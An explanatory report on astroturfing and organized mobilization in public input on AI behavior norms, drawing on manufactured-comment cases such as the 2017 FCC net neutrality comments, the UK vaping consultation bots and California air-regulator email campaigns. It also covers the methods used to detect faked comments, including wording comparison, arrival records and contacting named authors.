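# Astroturfing and organized mobilization in public input on how AI should behave

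## Public input on AI behavior and what it means to capture it

Companies that build AI chatbots write behavior norms, which are rules and principles for how an AI model should respond to its users. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, sets out its norms in the Model Spec, first released in 2024. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its document a constitution and released a new one in January 2026.

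OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains how one of these documents works. Staff train models to follow the text and then test whether they do. Some rules are hard limits that neither users nor outside developers can switch off, such as the one against helping to make a bomb. More are defaults, which generally hold until a user or developer asks for something else.

A single norm can change an answer a good deal. Suppose a user asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company. OpenAI wants the model to mention the heavy regulation and the competition and then help with the plan, as it explains under the heading "Assume best intentions". It treats an answer that first walks the user through the ethics of selling tobacco as a violation. A tobacco firm would welcome the first answer, but anti-smoking campaigners might well prefer the second. The norm sets the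 target for the model's behavior, though OpenAI concedes that training can lag behind the text and never covers every situation.

At present, company staff choose the targets. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Model Spec, and a group from several departments approves the final wording. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (August 2026), the Yale political theorist Hélène Landemore objects that Anthropic wrote its latest constitution similarly, with a small internal team, a handful of outside experts and some input from the model itself. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, extends the complaint to AI policy as a whole, arguing that executives and officials make decisions in private meetings that voters cannot influence.

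Opinion polls only partly fill the gap. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reports on five national polls taken in 2026, in which between 55% and 77% of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down, though each pollster worded the question differently. A company can learn from such figures that people are uneasy, but not what to do about the would-be tobacco entrepreneur. *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance* (Frazier, 2026) makes a similar point about regulation, for which polls give only broad indicators of what people would accept. This is why there is interest in public input processes, which are organized ways of asking people outside the company or regulator what the norms should be. The sponsor of such a process is the company, agency or institute that commissions it and receives the result.

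### Three ways of asking

The oldest method is open comment, in which the sponsor publishes a question or a draft and anyone may write in. US agencies do this for most new regulations. The nearest equivalent for a behavior-norms document is OpenAI's feedback form for its Model Spec. OpenAI credits the forms, published criticism and organized consultations with many changes to the text, but does not say how many people have written in. The United Nations ran a more formal consultation before its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026. *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Davies, 2026) describes how the co-chairs invited written submissions. That consultation covered AI governance in general, and model behavior was at most a small part of it.

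Opt-in online participation is also open to anyone, but the sponsor asks everyone the same things and can therefore count the answers. On a typical voting platform, people agree or disagree with short statements and can add their own. The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that designs public consultations on technology, used such a tool in a June 2023 pilot with OpenAI to rank the AI risks that worried Americans most (Andresen, 2023, *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence*). By far the largest opt-in exercise on AI collected interviews instead of votes. Landemore reports that in 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries in one week, mostly about how they used AI and what they hoped for from it. The voting exercise most directly about how AI should behave took place in 2023, when Anthropic and the Collective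 Intelligence Project gathered principles from roughly 1,000 Americans. It recruited its voters, so it falls between opt-in voting and the recruited groups described next.

The sponsor of a recruited or randomly drawn group seeks out its participants. Meta has run Community Forums on AI with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which has since announced a forum on AI agents with several companies. Organizers recruit a representative sample in each country, give people briefing materials, have them discuss in small groups and let them question experts. Siu (2025), in *Let the Public Govern AI*, reports 1,500 participants from six countries across two forums on chatbots and agents; Landemore reports more than 1,000 at each of the 2023 and 2024 forums. Sortition is the selection of participants by lottery, usually with quotas so that the group resembles the population. An assembly is a group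 chosen by sortition that hears evidence, deliberates and makes recommendations.

Public input exercises on AI are no longer rare. The University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026) describes a case book of more than 80 participatory exercises on AI over five years, with over 200,000 participants from more than 95 countries.

### Astroturfing, mobilization and capture

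Capture happens when an interest group, or the sponsor itself, steers the result away from what the consulted public would have concluded. It is hard to prove because nobody observes that conclusion. An investigator can show that somebody submitted false comments, but it is much harder to show that those comments changed the final rule.

Astroturfing and organized mobilization can both lead to capture. Astroturfing is organized activity made to look like spontaneous public opinion, either by using fake identities or by hiding who is behind it. The name comes from AstroTurf, a brand of artificial grass, and contrasts with "grassroots." Organized mobilization means getting real supporters to take part in large numbers, openly or not. The two overlap when a hidden sponsor mobilizes real people, and it helps to distinguish four situations.

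Sometimes the participants are fake. In April 2026 an advocacy group received an interview request about a Tennessee AI bill from a reporter whom nobody could trace. Model Republic's *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* (2026) concluded that the reporter was a bot and that its news site published AI-generated articles attacking critics of the AI industry. Model Republic, a project of an AI watchdog group that takes a side in these disputes, writes only that a super PAC it links to OpenAI "appears" to fund the site. Techdirt's *Fake Consumer Group Using AI To Generate Fake Support For Paramount Merger* (2026) reports the same technique being used to support a media merger.

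In other cases the names belong to real people who never agreed to take part. The best-known example is from 2017, when a US regulator asked for comments on repealing its net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic alike. It received millions of comments under the names of people who had not written them. Checking that a name and address exist doesn't catch these comments, because the names and addresses are real.

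A hidden sponsor can also mobilize real, willing people. In January 2026 OpenAI and Common Sense Media, a child-safety advocacy group, announced that they were merging their rival California ballot proposals on chatbots and children. CalMatters (2026) reported that the merged measure would require developers to estimate users' ages and undergo independent audits. The Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition then asked child-safety organizations for their support. Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI*, which draws on reporting by the San Francisco Standard, describes participants who were startled to learn that OpenAI was funding the coalition. Futurism calls the coalition a front group founded by lawyers working for OpenAI. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Pledged $10 Million in Secret Funding* attributes the $10 million figure to the Wall Street Journal.

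The organizations in that case were genuine, and presumably many of them did want stronger protection for children. OpenAI's support for the measure was also public. But the coalition's request left out the one fact that would have led some recipients to read it more carefully. Individuals can also promote a campaign's message without its backing being disclosed. According to Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* (2026), more than 80 influencers on X were likely paid to promote largely pro-industry articles, and most of their posts gave no sign of payment.

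Finally, a group may mobilize its supporters openly. A union, church or trade association might email its members and ask them to vote in a consultation. This is not improper. *AI and Democratic Publics*, an essay by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han for the Knight First Amendment Institute, criticizes research on AI and democracy for concentrating on lotteries and reasoned debate at the expense of the lasting, organized publics on which democratic politics depends. In *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, a post about that essay, Farrell describes real democracy as "actors struggling over power and resources". On this view, people who treat every organized participant in a consultation as a contaminant misunderstand politics.

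Open mobilization can still make a count misleading. Suppose a company asks whether its chatbot should refuse to imitate living authors. A thousand people respond on their own initiative, and 400 of them (40%) say yes. A writers' union then tells its members about the vote, and 250 of them respond, all saying yes. The total is now 650 out of 1,250, or 52%. In general, if *n* people take part unprompted and a share *p* of them (less than half) supports a proposal, a united group needs more than *n*(1 − 2*p*) additional votes (200 in this example) to reverse the result.

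All 650 of those votes are sincere, but the company would be wrong to announce that 52% of the public wants the rule. Even the original 40% was a shaky estimate of public opinion, since people who respond unasked are seldom typical, and the 52% mostly measures how good the union is at sending email. This would matter much less if the company read the responses for their arguments, because the union's case is as strong or weak with one signature as with 250. The effect of open mobilization therefore depends largely on what the sponsor wants to learn. It does little harm if the sponsor is looking for reasons, helps somewhat in measuring how strongly some people feel, and spoils any estimate of what the whole population thinks.

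### The steps of a process

Sponsors make several choices before anyone takes part. Andresen lists the ones that the Collective Intelligence Project's founders thought essential: which decision the input should affect, whom to ask, how to phrase the question and which tools to use. A full process then follows the eight steps below, but many exercises skip some of them. A feedback form, for example, has almost no steps between the open call and the drafting.

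| Step | What happens | Who could distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Open call | The sponsor announces the question and invites people to take part | The sponsor, through its wording; outside groups that send in fake or mobilized participants |
| Recruitment | A survey company or lottery organizer finds participants | Respondents who lie about who they are; groups whose members accept invitations unusually often |
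| Screening | Organizers exclude some people on the basis of entry questions, for example because they have a stake | Applicants who conceal a stake; the sponsor, which defines what a stake is |
| Briefing | Participants read materials and hear from experts | Whoever chooses the experts and edits the materials; interest groups that lobby for a place |
| Discussion | Participants talk the question over, usually with a facilitator | Committed members, who come to win others to a fixed position; facilitators |
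| Weighting | Analysts count some answers more and others less, so that the group matches the population | Analysts and the sponsor, through the characteristics they choose to match |
| Drafting | Staff turn the answers into behavior norms | The sponsor's staff, and anyone who has their ear |
| Audit | Somebody checks whether the result follows from the input | The sponsor, if it picks the auditor or holds back the data |

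Outside groups have the best chance to influence a public input process early on, when it has to admit strangers. The sponsor can influence it at every step and has little competition by the drafting stage, so a process that keeps out every fake account can still be captured by its sponsor.

### The record so far, and the proposals of 2026

No published investigation appears to have documented the capture of a public input process on AI behavior norms. This is weak reassurance, because such processes are few and recent, most have been advisory, and outsiders have had little reason to check them closely. The California coalition is the closest known case, but it campaigned for legislation. Most of the evidence on how capture works, and on which defenses help, comes from government rulemaking, survey research and citizens' assemblies on other subjects. Some of it applies to AI less clearly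 than the rest.

Interest groups have the money to try to influence public consultations on AI behavior. AI developers, executives and investors gave more than $180 million ahead of the 2026 midterm elections to super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, and to groups that do not disclose their donors, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). So far, interest groups have had little reason to spend money on consultations because the sponsors could ignore the results, but several current proposals would give them more reason to do so.

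The idea of having randomly chosen citizens govern AI goes back at least to *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023). In September 2026, just after the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI had publicly agreed that AI development needed pacing, Landemore and Tang (2026) argued in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* that agreement among chief executives would not be enough. They compare the situation to a stag hunt, a game in which all the hunters do best if they cooperate, but each will settle for a hare if they stop trusting the others. A lab or a country will slow down only if it can trust its rivals to do the same, and evaluators who are engaged by the labs and apply the labs' own risk thresholds cannot provide that trust. Landemore and Tang want a global citizens' assembly, independent of both the labs and national governments.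 Such an assembly would be useful only to the extent that people believed it was independent, so a plausible rumor of capture could do nearly as much damage as actual capture.

A month earlier, Landemore had set out a faster plan with three tiers. AI models would first consult hundreds of millions of people through the companies' chatbots and produce an interim global constitution for AI within months. Live online deliberation would then test and enrich that text, and national assemblies leading up to a global one could ratify or replace it. Landemore admits that the first tier could draw on an unrepresentative part of humanity and that the models summarizing the answers have skewed values. The companies that the constitution is supposed to guide would also sponsor this tier. The resulting text would have no legal force, and Landemore compares its likely influence to that of the Universal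 Declaration of Human Rights.

*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, an August 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that citizens' assemblies set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, and judge afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately.

*A Citizens Track on AI Governance* (Davies et al., 2026) calls for community assemblies around the world and for "docking points" at which international bodies would have to hear and respond to the assemblies' conclusions, starting with the UN dialogue and a 2027 AI summit in Geneva. Davies and colleagues argue that participation makes governance more resistant to capture. That may be true if the alternative is a closed meeting between officials and companies. But community assemblies are designed to be easy to convene, and Citizens' Track on AI held workshops in September 2026 on a toolkit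 to help communities run them. An interest group could use the toolkit too, so whoever runs a docking point will have to decide whose assemblies count.

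## Open comment periods and manufactured comments

US federal agencies must consider the comments from an open comment period when they write regulations, but they do not have to follow the majority. The legal purpose of the comment period is to collect arguments and evidence. But officials, lobbyists and journalists like to cite comment totals, so an interest group can benefit from raising them.

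Manufactured comments are produced in bulk and submitted as though individual members of the public had sent them. Whoever produces them needs text and, usually, names to put on it. Four cases from the United States and Britain show how people have obtained both. Like the agencies in these cases, a company that posts an online feedback form about its AI's behavior norms has to decide whether the people writing in are who they appear to be.

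### The net neutrality comments of 2017

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telephone and internet companies, received more than 22 million comments on its 2017 proposal to repeal the net neutrality rules. In May 2021, the office of New York Attorney General Letitia James published its investigation of the comments, *How U.S. Companies & Partisans Hack Democracy to Undermine Your Voice*. According to HuffPost, the investigation found that about 18 million of the comments were not genuine.

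Broadband for America, a coalition of major internet providers and trade groups, paid $4.2 million for a campaign that generated 8.5 million fake comments, nearly half of all the fakes, according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021). The campaign also produced half a million letters to Congress. It aimed to give the repeal "volume and intellectual cover", according to Arbel (2021) in *New York Attorney General*.

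The coalition, working through a lobbying firm and other vendors, used six lead generators to find supporters. Lead generators are marketing companies that gather people's contact details, often by offering something free, and sell the details to businesses looking for customers. These six were supposed to use prizes such as gift cards to persuade people to put their names to a comment. Had they done so, the campaign would have been a paid mobilization of real people. The comments would have been a poor measure of opinion, since some participants would have cared mainly about the gift card, but each would have come from a willing person.

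The lead generators submitted comments in the names of people who had never agreed to them. One advertising firm copied about 1.4 million names from breached data, according to BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A “Secret Campaign”*. The others had less need to steal names, because lead generators collect long lists of real names and addresses in their normal business.

The campaign cost about 50 cents per comment ($4.2 million divided by 8.5 million). That is very little for finding someone, explaining a telecommunications rule to them and getting their agreement, especially with several companies each taking a share. It is a more typical price for a name on a marketing list. The price alone does not show that the buyers knew what they were getting, but it might have prompted them to ask.

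Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign* reports that James's office found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud. The office therefore did not find that they had broken New York law, although Law&Crime quotes it as saying that the conduct of the companies and their lobbying firm "raises serious concerns". BuzzFeed News adds that people in the campaign ignored red flags. A chain of subcontractors makes this outcome likely even if nobody plans it, because the companies at the bottom have a reason to fabricate and the client can truthfully say that it only ordered signatures.

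The penalties also fell on companies at the bottom of the chain. In 2021 three lead generators, Fluent, Opt-Intelligence and React2Media, agreed to pay $4.4 million. In 2023 three more companies, LCX, Lead ID and Ifficient, agreed to pay $615,000, according to Insurance Journal (2023). Good Jobs First, which tracks corporate penalties, lists LCX's share as $400,000. Together the six companies agreed to pay about $5 million, a little more than the whole campaign had cost. But the last of them settled six years after the comments were submitted, long after the repeal.

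Law Street Media's *New York AG Investigation Report Finding 18 Million Fake Comments* reports that three of the industry campaign's lead generators had also worked on more than 100 unrelated campaigns. The investigators attributed another million fake comments in other rulemakings to this work, along with more than 3.5 million fake signatures on letters and petitions to officials.

On the other side of the debate, a 19-year-old college student submitted 7.7 million comments supporting the net neutrality rules, and an unknown source sent another 1.6 million. HuffPost reports that these comments used names and addresses invented by software rather than those of real people. The 9.3 million comments opposing the industry's position made up slightly more than half of the fakes in the docket.

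The two sets of fakes therefore roughly cancelled out, and a reader who counted all 22 million comments would have learned almost nothing about public opinion. Neither set is likely to have decided the outcome, since the commission went ahead with the repeal it had proposed. The fakes' clearest effect was to make the four million or so comments that were probably genuine hard to pick out.

### The British vaping consultation of 2023

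Faking responses to a consultation made up largely of tick-box questions takes less than faking the net neutrality comments, which needed names and text. From 12 October to 6 December 2023, the UK's Department of Health and Social Care asked the public about its plan to permanently ban tobacco sales to anyone born in 2009 or later, and about measures against vaping by children, including restrictions on disposable vapes. The UK government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024) reports that the department received 118,756 responses and rejected 90,835 of them, or 76%, as the work of bots.

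Officials gave two reasons for rejecting these responses. The data did not fit the route a person filling in the questionnaire by hand would have taken, and many of the responses were duplicates that arrived in rapid succession from a small number of IP addresses.

Counting the bot responses would have reversed the result. Among the 27,921 responses that the department kept, 79.6% of those who answered the question wanted restrictions on disposable vapes and 18% did not. Nason Maani of the University of Edinburgh and Anna Gilmore of the University of Bath examined the episode in a short paper in *Tobacco Control* in October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) reports their calculation that 81.3% would have appeared to oppose restrictions if the department had accepted every response.

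By the same calculation as in the writers' union example, with at most 27,921 genuine answers and 18% of them opposed, the sender needed fewer than 18,000 extra responses to cause that reversal. The department flagged about five times that many.

Maani and Gilmore obtained more detail through a freedom of information request. None of the flagged responses contained any written text, although the form had 27 boxes for it. All but two of the 90,835 answered just three questions, and more than 99.9% of these opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. The same number said they had heard about the consultation on social media. Whoever sent them cared about one question and ignored the government's main proposal, the lifetime tobacco ban.

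The *Guardian* described these as AI bots, but the paper refers to bots and automated responses and does not identify the technology. Ticking the same three boxes 90,000 times does not require a language model, and an ordinary script could have done it even in 2003.

The researchers could not check the department's classification. The department refused their first request because of cost and a second because it considered the metadata exempt from disclosure, so they received the answers without the technical records used to identify the senders. The answers are so uniform that mass automation remains by far the most likely explanation. Still, the department had already announced its policy when it opened the consultation. It then discarded three-quarters of the responses, nearly all of them hostile to one of its proposals, on evidence that no outsider has seen. It was probably right, but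 a sponsor that wanted to discard inconvenient comments would give much the same account.

No one knows who sent the 2023 responses either. Maani and Gilmore say that the scale and uniformity suggest a coordinated campaign. They point to the tobacco industry's record of trying to influence consultations through mass submissions, but do not attribute the 2023 responses to any company. In an earlier British consultation, on plain cigarette packaging, 665,989 of 668,433 responses came from campaigns. Campaign responses usually come from supporters who sign or forward a standard text, so this case is closer to mobilization than to automation.

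The ban on disposable vapes went ahead, and the Tobacco and Vapes Act became law on 29 April 2026. A spokesperson said the department's controls had "worked effectively in this case".

### Emails to California's air regulators

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board voted on two rules that would have added fees to new gas furnaces and water heaters, starting at $100 for furnaces and $50 for water heaters, to encourage households to buy electric ones. Gas appliances emit nitrogen oxides, which help to form smog, and the district estimated that the rules would prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths. A typical agenda item draws fewer than ten comments. The district received more than 20,000 emails opposing these rules, and the board rejected them by 7 votes to 5.

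The *Los Angeles Times* later traced the emails to CiviClick, a Washington company that sells advocacy campaign software it advertises as AI-powered. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* reprints the investigation. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had already taken credit for the campaign, including in a sponsored article on a trade website. Klink is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include Sempra, the owner of the Southern California Gas Company, which publicly opposed the rules. That connection is suggestive, but Klink did not answer the newspaper's questions about who paid for the campaign, and nobody has established who did.

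It is unclear how many of the emails were manufactured. CiviClick did not respond to the *Times*, but its chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, had told the trade press that the company contacted more than half a million people in the region from its own database of advocates. If that is accurate, about 4% of those contacted agreed to send a message, and the campaign was a large mobilization with an undisclosed sponsor. Klink likewise says that the campaign informed residents about the cost of the rules and made it easy for them to object. But three of the few supposed senders who answered the district's inquiries knew nothing about their emails. Their answers show that there was a problem, but too few people replied to estimate how widespread it was.

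The role of AI is just as uncertain. CiviClick's website offers AI assistance for writing customized letters in place of the form letters that such campaigns traditionally send, but nobody has shown how the South Coast campaign used it. The headline over the reprinted article presents as fact that AI generated the comments and that they swayed the board, though the article itself is more careful on both points.

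People inside the agency told the *Times* that the emails almost certainly influenced the decision. The vote was 7 to 5, so two members changing sides would have reversed it, and a modest influence could have been enough. But members could also have voted no for other reasons. A federal appeals court had struck down Berkeley's ban on gas in new buildings in 2023, and a Trump-appointed federal prosecutor warned the board before the vote that his office would challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances. About 250 people joined the meeting, and many of the opponents among them were worried about the cost of upgrading their homes. By Klink's count, almost 40 local governments also objected.

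Canary Media reports that environmental and public health groups have pressed state and local officials to investigate whether much of the opposition was fake. Outsiders can't demand CiviClick's records, so they must rely on the company's description of its own work.

A similar dispute arose in the Bay Area in March 2026. The Sierra Club's *Advocates Call for Investigation into AI Campaign that Used Residents' Identities* (2026) alleges that a campaign used real residents' personal information, without their knowledge or consent, to send fake emails to board members of the Bay Area Air District. It names the organizer as the Common Sense Coalition, an industry association backed by the Bay Area Council, a business group. The coalition is separate from Common Sense Media, the child-safety group that joined OpenAI's California ballot measure. Advocates asked California's attorney general and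 three district attorneys to investigate.

These accusations come from the campaign's opponents and deserve more caution than the findings of the New York investigation. If they are true, the method is the same one the lead generators used in 2017, when they put real people's names on messages those people had never approved. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club had earlier told the *Times* about a Bay Area letter campaign that ran on Speak4, another platform that advertises its use of AI. As at South Coast, this does not show that AI wrote the letters.

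On 4 November 2026 the Bay Area board delayed its zero-emission requirement for new residential water heaters until 1 January 2028, according to the Bay Area Air District's *Building Appliances*. It also exempted qualifying low-income owners and homes with serious electrical or space constraints. The district's summary does not link these changes to the letters, and concern about costs alone could explain them.

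### How the cases came to light, and what AI changes

The British department quickly found the bots itself because it held technical records showing how each response had arrived. The FCC's fake comments took much longer to uncover. BuzzFeed News published an investigation of them in 2019, and James's office, which could demand documents from the companies, reported two years later. In Los Angeles, the number of emails made staff suspicious, and reporters then used public records requests to find the platform behind them, with some help from Klink's willingness to advertise the campaign. The Bay Area allegation depends on whether the residents named on the emails sent them, and only those residents can confirm that.

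In each case, the useful evidence was mostly about where the comments came from rather than what they said. These cases are a skewed sample, because nobody can list the campaigns that escaped notice. The known campaigns were conspicuous. One sent tens of thousands of identical responses from a few connections, and another sent 20,000 emails to a board that usually gets a handful. Maani told the *Guardian* that future campaigns may be harder to catch.

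AI has lowered the cost of mass-producing comments less than is often reported, because bulk comments were already cheap. If a language model costs $10 per million tokens (the word fragments in which developers measure text), a 300-token comment, or about 200 words, would cost a third of a cent, and 8.5 million of them about $25,000. Broadband for America paid $4.2 million, but that money was supposed to buy the agreement of real people. A company that skipped getting that agreement could reuse a few stock paragraphs for nothing. The student who sent 7.7 million comments did so years before ChatGPT existed.

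A campaign that wanted 20,000 differently worded letters once had to find 20,000 people to write them, or shuffle phrases in a template and risk someone noticing the pattern. A language model can write each letter separately, with its own tone, complaint and family circumstances. An official who sorts comments by wording will immediately spot identical letters, but may well mistake the varied ones for thousands of people reaching the same view independently.

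A newer European case shows this use of AI more directly than the four above. The Dutch broadcaster NOS and the journalism platform Pointer found that the tobacco company Philip Morris had used AI to generate hundreds of fake "citizen" responses opposing stricter EU rules on vapes, according to DutchNews' *Philip Morris used AI to generate public opposition to EU rules*. That is far fewer than the millions in the FCC case, but the smaller number makes sense if the purpose was to look like a crowd of individual citizens to someone who would read the responses.

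Reading comments for their arguments and ignoring the count helps protect sponsors against duplicated arguments, but it works less well against invented experience. Some respondents to the British consultation described how their health had improved after they switched from smoking to vaping, and officials reasonably treated these accounts as relevant to the policy. A consultation on AI behavior norms would invite similar testimony, such as a parent's account of what a chatbot told a teenager or a nurse's explanation of why a refusal caused harm. One such story can influence a drafter more than a thousand votes, and a model can now write a convincing one about a person who does not exist.

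Manufactured comments would also be harder for outsiders to detect at an AI company than at a public agency. Outsiders could investigate the American cases because the FCC's comments were open to inspection and California's regulators had to answer public records requests. A private company has no such duty. If an interest group flooded the company's feedback form, only the company's own staff could notice, and they would not have to tell anyone.

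## Detecting manufactured comments and deciding what to do with them

A sponsor that suspects manufactured comments can compare their wording, look at how and when they arrived, study how people filled in the form, and ask the people named on them. Checks on text and technical records take little effort, but they can only raise suspicion. A comment is fake if the person named on it does not exist or never agreed to it, and often only that person can confirm whether they agreed.

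### Comparing the wording

Some US agencies use de-duplication software to find and group identical or nearly identical comments, according to *Adoption of Recommendations* (2021) by the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal agency that advises other agencies on procedure.

A common method looks for runs of words that comments share. A program splits each comment into overlapping sequences of, say, five words, then divides the number of sequences that two comments have in common by the number that appear in either. A 200-word form letter contains 196 such sequences. If a supporter adds a 20-word personal sentence at the top, the new letter contains 216, so the two letters score 196/216, or 91%, and the program groups them. Two letters that a language model writes separately from the same brief may score close to zero.

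De-duplication also catches people who have done nothing wrong, such as a union member who sends the union's template under their own name. In a statement published with the ACUS text, the legal scholar Nina Mendelson points out that well-funded companies hire lawyers to draft their comments, yet everyone still attributes the views to the companies. She would likewise attribute views expressed in a group's wording to the individuals who submit them.

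Newer software can group comments by meaning, so that fifty differently worded complaints about the price of a furnace end up together. This helps whoever has to read them, but similar meaning is poor evidence of fraud, because people who dislike paying more for a furnace will say so without prompting.

Length is no better as a filter. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of the evidence that commenters cite in US dockets on AI, excluded the 10,452 comments shorter than two pages. Individuals wrote at least 8,327 of them. That may be reasonable for a study of citations, but a sponsor that did the same would exclude mostly ordinary people, and a language model can write three pages as easily as one.

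AI detectors, which estimate whether a machine wrote a passage, could help identify manufactured comments whose wording varies. The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn't Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)* describes a test of one detector, Pangram, on all 144 comments in two FCC proceedings. Pangram classified 131 as fully human and two as fully AI-generated. Both proceedings were technical and drew mainly companies and advocacy organizations, so the result provides little evidence about mass campaigns.

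Detectors make mistakes. Pew Research Center ran a version of Pangram on a large sample of web pages, and it flagged 0.4% of .gov pages and 1.1% of .com pages from early 2021. Very few people were publishing AI text then, so most of those flags must have been false alarms. Suppose that 400 of 20,000 comments are AI fakes and a detector finds 320 of them. With a 1% false alarm rate, it will also flag 196 of the 19,600 genuine comments, so nearly two in five flagged comments will be genuine. Research summarized in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) suggests that paraphrasing and translation can defeat detectors and that their errors can fall unevenly on particular groups of authors.

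Even a perfect AI-text detector would not show whether a comment is fake, because people can write letters under stolen names and real commenters can use chatbots to polish their own letters. One of the FCC comments, from the satellite operator Embratel TVSAT, scored 4% or less in its opening passages and more than 50% in most of the later, more routine ones. The institute guesses that lawyers wrote the core and used AI to draft the rest. Claude wrote the institute's own post, as the first line discloses, with prompting from the institute's president, Scott Wallsten, but that doesn't make Wallsten's views fake.

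### Arrival records and answer patterns

Technical records are harder to disguise than prose. Nextgov's *Agencies Should Be More Transparent About Public Comments, GAO Says* (2019) reports that all ten agencies reviewed by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, collected details such as IP addresses, operating systems and timestamps. Such records exposed the British vaping bots.

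Checks on when and from where comments were sent work less well when a campaign platform sends messages on its supporters' behalf. The messages then come from the platform's servers, often in a burst, whether or not the named people agreed. Regulations.gov, the main US government site for comments, provides an interface that lets organizations submit comments in bulk. Timing alone would also have cast suspicion on both sides of the dispute over gas appliances in Los Angeles. The regional air district, South Coast AQMD, lists batches of 9,331 and 14,369 comments in opposition, each received on a single day. It also lists a batch of 1,685 in support, and another of 936 from the local Sierra Club. People in one office or university may also share an internet address, and a patient sender can spread messages over many connections and several weeks.

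A sponsor that uses a questionnaire can look for answers that a person would be unlikely to give. The British bots' near-identical answers are the clearest example. No single form was conclusive, because a real vaper who cared only about disposable vapes might also have answered three questions and closed the page, and campaign groups often suggest which questions their supporters should answer. The pattern was convincing because it recurred about 90,000 times. A language model could fill in every box differently and plausibly, which would leave only the arrival records as evidence.

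### Asking the named authors

According to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*, South Coast's staff looked at language patterns and metadata, then contacted about 175 of the people whose names were on the emails to ask whether they had sent the message or authorized someone else to send it. Of the five who replied, two said yes and three said they knew nothing about it.

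Three denials out of five is 60%, but five replies are too few for a precise estimate. The standard exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to about 95%. If only 15% of the emails were fake, five random replies would include three or more denials about 2.7% of the time. If 95% were fake, they would include three or fewer about 2.3% of the time. Any share between 15% and 95% is reasonably compatible with what the district saw.

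That interval assumes that the five people who replied were a random sample of the senders, which they were not. About 170 people did not reply. If all of them had sent their emails, the share of fakes among the 175 would be 2%, and if none had, it would be 99%. Nonresponse could bias the result either way. People whose names were misused have a reason to reply, while people who did write may see no need to, which would overstate the share of fakes. But invented people never reply, which would understate it. A message from a cybersecurity team asking whether you sent an email also looks a lot like phishing. The district said it had too few responses to draw a definitive conclusion.

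The GAO has done this properly, on a much larger scale. RegReport's *Did you say that?* (2019) describes how it began emailing more than 10,000 randomly selected commenters in June 2019 to ask whether they had submitted their comments. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2021) gives the results for ten agencies, with margins of error of nine percentage points or less. Depending on the agency, 48% to 87% of the people surveyed confirmed their comments and 5% to 30% denied them, so at least 22% did neither at the agency with the fewest confirmations. The comments dated from 2013 to 2017, and some people had probably forgotten them.

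These figures are a useful baseline for South Coast. If the true rate of denials there were 30%, as at the worst agency in the GAO's survey, five replies would include three or more denials about one time in six. The three denials are good reason to investigate further, but they do not establish that the campaign was worse than what some federal agencies routinely receive.

A usable check would contact the people named on a random sample of all the comments, not just the suspicious ones, and would need around 120 replies for a margin of error of nine points. At South Coast's response rate of 3%, that means writing to more than 4,000 people, so reminders and phone calls are a better use of effort than a longer mailing list. They also reduce nonresponse bias, which a larger mailing would not. The message should include the text of the comment and ask whether the person wrote it, let a campaign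 send it or had never seen it. Staff should ask a comparison group of ordinary commenters the same questions to find out how many people deny comments they did send.

The check would still face two obstacles. Most comments at eight of the ten agencies the GAO studied had no email address, and anyone who forges a name can also supply a fake one. The check also has to finish before the decision, but the GAO took more than two years to publish its results, and a sponsor with a drafting deadline has only weeks.

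### Substance and volume

US law makes the problem of manufactured comments less urgent than it looks. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 entitles interested people to submit "data, views, or arguments" on a proposed rule, and courts require agencies to respond to any comment that raises a significant issue. A single comment can trigger that duty, and ten thousand copies of it add nothing to the duty. According to the GAO, agencies must consider the substance of a comment rather than who sent it, and they need not collect or verify anyone's identity. Marcum and Paine (2026), who both used to read and answer such comments as federal employees, point out in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that the act also doesn't require agencies to weigh the volume of comments.

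The comment totals published on Regulations.gov are unreliable. Until September 2026, anyone who attached a file to a comment could declare that it represented up to 999,999 people, and the site added that number to the published count. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, describe trying this on a Bureau of Land Management rule, where the count rose from 310 to more than a million by the next day. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a federal grants rule that had received about 164,000. A maintenance order for one model of aircraft still shows 656,575 comments received and four posted. The agency that runs the site has stopped asking how many people a comment represents, but it has not corrected the old totals.

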